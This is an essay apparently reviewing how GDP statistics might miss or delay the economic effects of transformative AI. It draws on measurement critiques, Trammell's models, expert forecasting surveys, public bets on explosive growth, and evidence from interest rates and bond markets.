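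A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that chain weighting is now standard and that statisticians introduced it partly to deal with this problem. The objection weakens the claim about smoothness, since chained growth in the example above jumps to 41% in the first year. Wentworth accepts that dramatic growth in one sector raises chained GDP growth for a few years before falling prices reduce the sector's weight. His claim holds better for goods that start as a small share of spending. If AI services made up 0.1% of spending instead of 10%, the same tenfold increase would add only about half a percentage point to growth.

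Another commenter argued that cheap goods should count for less. In 1960 a transistor might have helped to plan a moon mission, while an extra one today might help someone play a game in high definition. This is a good defence of GDP as a measure of what a little more of each good is worth to buyers, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use GDP to date the arrival of a technology.

### New goods, free services and better quality

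Because a new product has no earlier price to compare with, growth figures miss the difference when it goes on sale for much less than buyers would have paid. One of the commenters imagined a pill that adds 30 years of healthy life. If it started out expensive and gradually became cheaper, GDP would rise substantially. If it were almost free from the first day, it would add little to GDP and might even lower it by putting much of the healthcare industry out of business.

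Free services have no share of spending, so the formula gives them no weight, however much people use them. One proposed remedy, GDP-B, is to survey people about how much money they would accept to give up a service.

Improvements in quality are also hard to measure. A subscription to an AI service may cost the same as last year while the model behind it has become far more capable, and statisticians have to judge how much extra output that represents. According to Korinek and McKelvey, official statisticians consider quality-adjusted price falls of even 20–30% a year unusual. They estimate, as an upper bound, that US growth would have been two percentage points higher in 2024 and four points higher in 2025 if the quality improvements they measure had passed fully into final output. Their quality adjustment relies on benchmark tests, and a model that scores twice as well on a test may not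 be twice as useful.

Much of AI's output also goes to firms. When a law firm buys an AI service, GDP includes what clients pay for legal advice and does not count the AI service separately. Better AI therefore raises real GDP only if the firm provides more or better advice and statisticians recognise the improvement.

The 2025 revision of the international accounting standards will solve only part of this. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) note in *Making AI Count* that the revision makes AI a distinct asset, but that AI remains difficult to value. The errors also run in both directions. Brookings' *Counting AI* points out that national accounts leave out costs of AI too, such as cyber risk and loss of privacy.

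### Work that AI does for AI

Inside an AI company, one system may write code, a second may test it, and a third may use the code to train a successor. None of these steps involves a sale. National accounts treat research and development as investment and value it largely by what the company spends. If better methods made each dollar of training ten times as productive, recorded investment might hardly change.

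In *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of Davidson's report, Korinek traces the problem to the definition of GDP. GDP covers goods that people consume and capital goods that help produce them, but the electricity and maintenance that an AI system uses are intermediate goods, like the flour a baker buys.

Korinek imagines two islands, one of humans and one of AIs. The humans sell oil and buy marvellous AI services, which remain a small part of what they consume. The AIs' technology doubles every year, but human GDP rises only modestly, and it could even fall if the AIs pushed up the price of energy. He considers it a central scenario that AI takes off while human GDP roughly stagnates.

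GDP statistics would still capture part of such a takeoff because, as Korinek acknowledges, building server farms adds to GDP. If the AI economy doubled its stock of server farms and robots every year, investment would soon dominate GDP unless the price of the equipment collapsed. A takeoff that GDP statistics miss is therefore most plausible if AI grows mainly through better software and cheaper hardware.

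### Trammell on full automation

Statisticians could in principle correct all these faults with better data. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell 2026) describes a problem that would remain even with perfect data. Real GDP behaves like a true quantity only if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions whether they are rich or poor. But richer people spend a smaller share of their income on food. Measured growth can then depend on the order in which goods arrive, and it can slow because of a change that makes everyone better off.

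His example is an economy that at first produces only food, with output growing at 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows at only 1% a year. People have as much food as they would have had anyway, plus music. As food becomes plentiful, each extra meal is worth less to them, so they spend a growing share of their money on music. GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%, and eventually real GDP is lower than it would have been without the quartet.

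Trammell also builds a model in which the supply of every good becomes infinite at some date, with newer goods reaching that point later. Measured growth stays constant because by the time a good is infinitely abundant, people spend nothing on it. Digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* are already nearly that abundant. Anyone can open as many free copies as they like, so readers spend their money on new books.

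Full automation could have a similar effect. Robots that did all the work could produce vastly more of every existing good and also invent new ones. If people kept shifting their spending to new goods while those were still scarce and their output was growing slowly, GDP growth might hardly rise, or might even fall. Unlike in the weak-link models, this could happen even if there were no task that only people could do.

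Assuming full automation, Trammell's central case is growth a million to ten million times faster than today's, based on how quickly robots might build more robots. But he is extremely uncertain, and gives a 50% chance that growth would peak between ten times and a trillion times today's rate. He also sees about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or the human touch, would permanently limit GDP before growth had risen more than tenfold.

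Overall, he thinks there is about an even chance that growth never exceeds ten times its present rate of 3%. That would be 30%, the usual threshold for explosive growth. These are rough personal judgements, but he is an economist who thinks full automation will probably happen.

### The same faults in older figures

If official statistics understate recent growth, Roodman's model might be less wrong than it looks, because the true growth rate in 2020 could have been closer to the model's 7% than the official figure was.

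Davidson gave two reasons to doubt this when a reader raised it in a discussion of the model. The model requires recent growth to be higher relative to earlier growth, but growth figures for the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries have the same faults, so correcting all the data might not have that effect. Estimates of what people would pay for free goods such as email and social media also seem too low to change GDP growth much.

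Old prices hide improvements in quality. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* describes research on dresses that sold for $5.98 in the 1920s. That price bought a plaid gingham dress in 1922, a silk and wool dress with embroidered sleeves in 1925, and an ornate all-silk dress in 1928.

Korinek and McKelvey also accept earlier findings that statisticians did undercount the value of digital technology, but by too little to explain the productivity slowdown. Even their upper bound for AI's unmeasured contribution wouldn't raise world growth to the level on the curve that explodes in 2047. The United States produces at most about a quarter of world output, so four extra points of US growth in 2025 would add about one point to world growth. Recorded world growth that year was 3.5%, compared with 8.7% on the curve.

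Some evidence suggests that standard measures miss a great deal. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) estimate how well off people are from how much they will pay to reduce their risk of death. By this measure, the value of an American's remaining life, in terms of wellbeing, may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas conventional calculations suggest it roughly doubled. But the estimate depends heavily on the interest rate. If the right rate is four percentage points higher than the one on Treasury bills, the same method shows wellbeing falling by more than half. The estimate also starts in 1940, so it can't show whether statistics understate recent growth more than growth in earlier centuries.

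If Trammell is right, the two periods may not be comparable. In an interview for Epoch AI's podcast, he imagined an economy whose only good is horses. Doubling the number of horses would double its GDP. With enough horses, its GDP would exceed any level, but its people might never live as well as a middle-class American does today.

For most of history, growth largely meant more people living in much the same way. Modern growth depends more on new kinds of goods. Trammell tentatively guesses that this change helps explain why growth in the leading economies has been so steady since birth rates fell. If so, the hyperbolic trend comes mainly from a period when GDP measured a different kind of progress, which is another reason not to extend it.

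Davidson's reply is convincing about the past, but it doesn't settle how well GDP would track a transformation by AI. Korinek and McKelvey argue that chips and the internet mostly helped people do things, so people's limited time capped how much the statistics could miss. If AI replaces people, that cap may disappear.

### A growth date that never arrives

Roodman fitted his model to measured output, so it predicts measured output. AI could transform production without recorded growth ever reaching 30%, in which case the forecast would fail even though the technology had arrived. The conversion formula would not work either, because the delay before output appears in recorded growth would be infinite and there would be no growth date to subtract it from.

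For example, suppose people spend 5% of their money on goods that AI has made abundant and 95% on goods whose output grows by 3% a year. For total growth to reach 30%, output of the abundant goods would have to grow by about 540% a year. If their share of spending fell to 1%, their output would have to grow by about 2,700%.

Cotra's definition of transformative AI (TAI) has the same weakness, because it measures AI by the growth it would cause. Suppose one AI system multiplies the output of existing goods and raises growth to 30%. A second system does the same but also creates many desirable new goods whose output grows slowly, and measured growth stays at 5%. People are better off with the second system, but if growth means real GDP growth, only the first counts as transformative.

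If GDP statistics show no acceleration, that is therefore weaker evidence against TAI than it seems. Several years of recorded growth above 30% would still be strong evidence that something had transformed production, because a single good that became very cheap would soon lose its weight in GDP and could not sustain such growth alone.

Recorded growth could also arrive late and suddenly. Korinek and McKelvey suggest that the price of AI services may stop falling so fast once AI competes directly with human workers, because buyers would compare that price with wages instead of with the price of last year's model. Growth in AI's capacity, which had barely affected GDP until then, could start to show up in it.

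### Other indicators

Measuring GDP at old prices would show faster growth, but Trammell rejects that solution. If someone turned the oceans into orange juice, GDP at old prices would explode, even though the main change would be free orange juice for people near the beach.

Energy use is a physical quantity, so measuring it requires no price weights, and some bets about AI's impact use it instead of GDP. Trammell recommends it for tracking how fast civilisation uses up its available resources. It is less suitable for dating the arrival of transformative AI, because chips and software keep getting more efficient. Korinek and McKelvey's estimates for US AI in 2025 show how much the choice of indicator matters.

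| Indicator | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Electricity costs | 102% |
| Spending on computing | 142% |
| Amount of computing | 214% |
| AI production, adjusted for quality | 2,271% |

Korinek and McKelvey also propose an "AI GDP", which treats the AI sector as a separate economy that imports electricity and labour and exports its services. Without adjustment for quality, AI GDP was about $250 billion in 2025, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. With the adjustment, it grew by about 2,600% in both 2024 and 2025. This measure could reveal a build-up of capacity that ordinary GDP misses, but its growth has already exploded while the wider economy has barely changed, so it would be a poor signal that AI had transformed the economy.

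Trammell and Jones's method covers new goods, free services and cleaner air, but it measures wellbeing rather than production. In slides from March 2026, they report that by this measure lifetime wellbeing fell by about 0.5% a year from 1980 to 2024. Either Americans' lives have become worse since 1980 despite the new technology, or the method isn't yet precise enough to detect a transformation.

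Korinek suggests looking for the conditions that would speed up growth, especially how easily technology can replace labour. This would be closer to measuring the cause than waiting for its effect on output. When he reviewed Davidson's 2021 report, he saw no clear sign in the data that labour had gradually become easier to replace over the previous two centuries.

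## What forecasts, bets and interest rates imply about the lag

Nobody can yet measure the lag between transformative AI (TAI) and faster growth, but anyone who forecasts both is implicitly forecasting the lag. Economists and AI experts have given such forecasts in surveys, a few people have bet on explosive growth, and bond prices may reflect what investors expect.

### Growth after rapid AI progress

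*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed four groups about the future of the US economy: 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 401 members of the public, and 38 superforecasters, who have exceptionally accurate track records. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete.

Karger and colleagues described three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all software jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and research that used to take years takes months or days. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not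 how much people use it, and a capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person.

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%. Their median forecast for US growth from 2025 to 2029 was 2.5% a year, and the other three groups' medians were almost identical. All four groups expected growth to be faster if AI progress is rapid, but not much faster, even two decades later.

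| Median forecasts for US growth in 2045–49 | Overall | After rapid AI progress by 2030 | After rapid progress, one-in-ten chance of at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 7.1% |

These forecasts imply a very long lag. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, yet the typical AI expert sees less than a 10% chance of double-digit growth in 2045–49. Unless growth peaks before then, the lag to 10% growth is probably more than 15 years, and growth may never reach 10%.

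Economists most often explained their forecasts by slow and uneven adoption, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. Their other answers suggest that adoption is only part of the explanation. In the rapid scenario, they expect generative AI to assist with 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050, but growth to rise only from 3.3% to 3.5%. This is partly because they expect fewer people to work, and they expect labour productivity growth to rise more, from 3.2% to 4.0%. Still, they seem to think that AI will have a modest effect on growth even after people use it for most of their work.

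The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, reports in its summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), that some of them also doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Davidson's reply to that kind of argument, that growth has risen tenfold before, applies here too.

If AI affects growth as little as these economists expect, we can learn almost nothing about a forecaster's view of AI from their growth forecast. For 2025–29, the economists' median forecasts are 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives 2.5%, which matches their overall forecast. Raising the probability of the rapid scenario from 14% to 28%, and lowering that of the slow scenario by the same amount, would increase the weighted average by less than 0.2 percentage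 points.

All of this is evidence of what people say they believe. Only about 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey, and those who did may have anchored on past growth, which the survey displayed prominently. No one can yet check a forecast for 2050.

### Do experts disagree about AI or about economics?

Published estimates of AI's effect on growth differ far more than the survey's medians. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists 14 estimates, ranging from 0.07 to 30 extra percentage points a year. Karger and colleagues quote Cunningham's explanation that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics".

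The assumptions in his list support this. The lowest estimate, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, assumes that within ten years AI will affect 4.6% of tasks and save 27% of the labour costs on each. Korinek and Suh's estimate of 18 points assumes that machines can do everything within 20 years. The estimate of 30 points comes from an Epoch AI model in which AI can do most tasks within two decades, though its lead author, Ege Erdil, personally expects growth that fast to take longer. The other estimates are all below three points.

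Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by analysing the variance in economists' forecasts. If you repeatedly picked a scenario at random, weighted by its average probability, then an economist, then a growth rate from the range that economist considers plausible, you would get a spread of growth rates. That spread has four sources.

| Source of variance in economists' growth forecasts | 2030 | 2050 |
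|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from the uncertainty that individual economists express. Almost all of the variance from disagreement between economists concerns how AI of a given capability would affect growth. For 2030, that disagreement accounts for roughly 50 times as much variance as disagreement about AI progress.

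A rough calculation shows why. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. Rapid progress adds about one percentage point to their growth forecasts, so a difference of 13 points in probability changes the overall forecast by only 0.13 points. But their forecasts for growth within the rapid scenario typically range from 2.9% to 4.5%.

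The result is therefore less surprising than it looks. If few economists expect AI to change growth much, differences in when they expect it to arrive can't cause much disagreement about growth. The method also counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. It merges the slow and moderate scenarios, even though the middle half of the economists' probabilities for the slow one ranged from 17% to 60%. The scenarios also stop at 2030, so the method counts any disagreement about AI progress between 2030 and 2050 as disagreement about AI's effects.

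Karger and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. Two people considering the same scenario may imagine different AI. They think this matters little because, in the written explanations, most people who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

Both conclusions can be right about their own evidence. Published models' results differ partly because they assume very different AI, whereas the survey holds AI roughly fixed. Even then, economists expect growth of 3.5% after AI surpasses people at most tasks, while Korinek and Suh's model gives 18% with full automation. The difference between "most" and "all" matters a great deal when the remaining tasks limit output, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

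### Later surveys, and AI that arrived early

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. In February 2026 its members gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than Karger and colleagues' respondents had, but their economic forecasts were about the same. This fits the idea that people can revise their AI dates without revising their growth dates.

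In the panel's first wave, in 2025, the average expert expected 23% of panel members to choose the rapid scenario in 2030. As a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) explains, this figure is not the probability that the scenario would happen.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, the median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming they do agree by then, the median forecast for the date was 2050. The panel's definition requires AGI to outperform 90% of professionals on nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, but allows it to cost up to five times as much as they do. At that price, it might not be profitable enough to meet Cotra's standard for TAI.

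A survey wave in June and July 2026 covered growth in all advanced economies, which has been about 2% a year over the past two decades. If AI progress is rapid by 2030, the median expert expects 5% growth in 2050 and gives a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a smaller change for developing economies, from 4.4% in 2025 to about 6%. The 5% forecast for advanced economies is close to what AI experts forecast for the United States in the earlier survey, and far below 30%.

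AI has reached some milestones much sooner than the panel expected. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported a forecast 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. Claude helped to prove one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. In the panel's spring survey, experts also predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Their median was 3.4 hours, and a new model reached 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

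By late 2026, AI systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, roughly what the slow scenario describes for 2030. In mathematics, AI has come close to the rapid scenario's description of research that takes months or days instead of years. However, a mathematician guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis, while the scenario describes autonomous researchers. The rapid scenario as a whole hasn't arrived, because nobody has shown that AI surpasses every freelance software engineer or that robots can help in any given home or factory.

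If AI keeps arriving earlier than these experts expected while growth follows their forecasts, the lag will be even longer than they implied. Or they may have underestimated growth too, and the output figures don't show it yet.

### Betting on growth

People who bet have a reason to be careful about what they claim. The economist Benjamin Moll and Imas had called double-digit growth extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and in August 2026 Moll offered to bet on that claim. He and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen.

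Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above its peak as of a year earlier. Because the comparison is with a previous peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The result depends on official US figures, even if they measure AI's effects imperfectly.

At odds of 4 to 1, each side breaks even if the chance of fast growth is 20%. MacAskill's side presumably thinks the chance is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower, so 20% falls between their beliefs and need not be the forecast of any of the five people betting. Someone might also want a chance well above 20% before betting on fast growth, because an extra dollar is worth less to people who have become much richer, and nobody collects if AI kills everyone. Becoming richer matters less for MacAskill's bet,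 because his winnings would go to charity.

MacAskill's side could lose the bet even if TAI has arrived. To win, they would need AI to be capable of causing such growth by the end of 2028 if the lag is five years, or by the end of 2023 if it is ten. If TAI arrived in 2030 and took five years to raise growth, they would lose. They would also lose if growth sped up in time but peaked at 12%. Even in the extreme scenario modelled by Korinek and colleagues, in which GDP grows by 15.4% in 2030, the bet would be close once population growth is subtracted.

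A 20% chance of winning the bet is compatible with a much higher chance of TAI. Someone might think TAI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and, if it does, a 40% chance of raising growth to 15% by the deadline. Their chance of winning would then be 20%. A win would be much stronger evidence about AI than a loss, though 15% is still below the 20–30% growth in Cotra's definition of TAI.

Earlier bets concern the whole world and allow more time. Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* gives the terms of one between Matthew Barnett, who expects AI to speed up growth greatly, and Ted Sanders. Caplan describes another in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*.

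| | Moll and MacAskill | Barnett and Sanders | Caplan and Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to happen | US output per person rises 15% above its earlier peak within a year | World output or energy use rises more than 30% above its previous yearly peak in a single year | World output reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half of it |
| Deadline | End of 2033 | Start of 2043 | End of 2044 |
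| Odds | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Break-even chance | 20% | 20% | 17% |

Roodman's original model gives an even chance of 30% growth by 2043, so anyone who trusted it would think the terms of the bet favored Barnett.

The two world bets can have different winners. If the world economy grew by 31% in one year and by 3% in every other year, Barnett would win, but Karnofsky would lose because the economy would be only about 2.3 times as large in 2044 as in 2024. If it grew by 7.2% every year, it would quadruple, so Karnofsky would win, but Barnett would lose unless energy use jumped. Karnofsky needs growth to speed up well before the deadline. If growth stayed at 3% until 2040, output would have to grow by about 26% a year for the last four years for him to win.

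Karnofsky's terms address two problems that the other bets don't. He wins if a catastrophe halves world output, so AI doesn't have to be good for the economy. And Caplan, who will judge the result, has agreed to count production that official figures might miss, such as autonomous AI systems building things in outer space. That reduces the measurement gap, but Karnofsky could still lose if AI arrives in 2042 and spreads slowly.

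Caplan also bet against Barnett on world output alone. Both of Barnett's bets pay out in the value of index funds bought in 2023 because, Caplan explains, $2,000 would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett were right. Barnett argues that an AI workforce could expand much faster than a human one. Caplan replies that there are hundreds of bottlenecks, especially political ones, and asks how output could more than double in a year when building permits take a decade. Barnett needs growth of only a little over 30% to win, but Caplan's objection applies to that too. The objection is about the lag, so Caplan could be right even if Barnett is right about the technology.

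### Why interest rates might reveal expectations

Far more money is at stake in bond markets. The economist Basil Halperin complains in an interview with Benzell and Fradkin (*Basil Halperin*) that no real long-term prediction market covers the arrival of advanced AI or very fast growth, so he and his co-authors looked at interest rates.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that long-term real interest rates (rates minus expected inflation) should rise if investors expect TAI. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, because extra money will be worth less to them, and people who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save for the time after that. Either way, people save less, so borrowers have to offer higher rates.

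In its simplest form, the relationship is

r = ρ + g/σ

where r is the real interest rate, g is the growth of consumption per person, ρ measures how much people prefer to have things sooner, and σ measures how willing they are to move consumption from one time to another. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. The effect would be large for any common estimate of σ. These run from 0.2 to 2, so the rate at 30% growth could be anywhere from 16% to 151%. A risk of extinction raises ρ.

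A small chance of explosive growth has a much smaller effect. Suppose that consumption grows by 1% a year, but that TAI might raise this to 30% from year 20 onwards. With the same ρ and σ, the yearly yield on a 30-year bond depends on the chance of that happening:

| Chance that growth rises to 30% in year 20 | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

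Investors value the bond mainly for the futures in which they will still need the money, so the yield stays low until explosive growth is quite likely. A 10% chance of extinction within the bond's 30-year term would have almost the same effect as a 10% chance of explosive growth, because the payment is worth little or nothing in either case. A real yield near 2% would therefore show that investors aren't nearly certain that TAI will transform the economy, but the yield would be almost the same whether they put the chance at 10% or zero.

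Chow and colleagues find that real rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth. They use inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. But those forecasters expected ordinary growth, so the evidence doesn't show what would happen to real rates if people expected growth near 30%.

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in January 2023, they pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either TAI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

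AI could also arrive well before the growth it causes. The 2023 paper defines TAI that goes well as technology that causes growth above 30%. It mentions an alternative definition, AI that can do every cognitive task, but treats the distinction as unimportant because such AI would plausibly speed up growth rapidly, which assumes a short lag. If investors in the example above are certain that such AI will arrive in year 20 but expect it to take ten years to raise growth, the 30-year bond yields 2.0%, the same as if they expected no TAI.

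The interest-rate test is therefore about when people will become richer or die, not when the technology will first exist. Low rates are evidence against early growth and early extinction, insofar as investors are well informed. They are evidence against early TAI only for someone who already expects the lag to be short.

Even fast growth might not raise rates. Chow and colleagues accept that if new goods keep appearing, as in Trammell's work, extra money could stay valuable however rich people become. It could also stay valuable if people care mainly about being richer than their neighbours. Greater uncertainty about growth also pushes rates down, because people save more to protect against bad outcomes.

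### How bond prices respond to new AI models

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bonds around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields on both ordinary and inflation-linked bonds fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that were good news about AI progress, as measured by a crowdsourced forecast. So investors seem to respond to AI, but in the opposite direction from the one Chow and colleagues' argument implies.

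Risk.net's *Rates investors unmoved by stories of AI bliss, or doom* reports that yields on long-dated bonds typically fell by more than 0.1 percentage points around AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. In the 30-year example, increasing the chance of explosive growth from zero to 3% would instead raise the yield by about 0.1 percentage points.

There are several possible explanations. In an earlier version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi showed that in a simple model the falls would mean investors had lowered their expectations of growth. It would be odd for better AI to make investors less optimistic about growth, and *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) treats the direction of the effect as a puzzle. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* offers a different explanation, that faster productivity growth would bring in more tax and make government debt safer, so investors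 would accept a lower yield.

Theorists also disagree about whether interest rates would rise or fall. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca. In Maresca's model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors require for holding shares instead of safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%. By contrast, in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people expect the wealthy to control more of the future AI workforce, so they compete to build up wealth beforehand. This raises both saving and interest rates, whereas in Chow and colleagues' account rates rise because people save less.

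If Maresca is right, low interest rates are not evidence against TAI, even if the lag is short. The level of rates is also hard to interpret because inflation-linked yields include compensation for risk and for holding bonds that are harder to sell. Looking at how yields change in the days around a model's release removes some of these influences, but it measures how much the release changed investors' expectations, not when they expect TAI or the growth to arrive.
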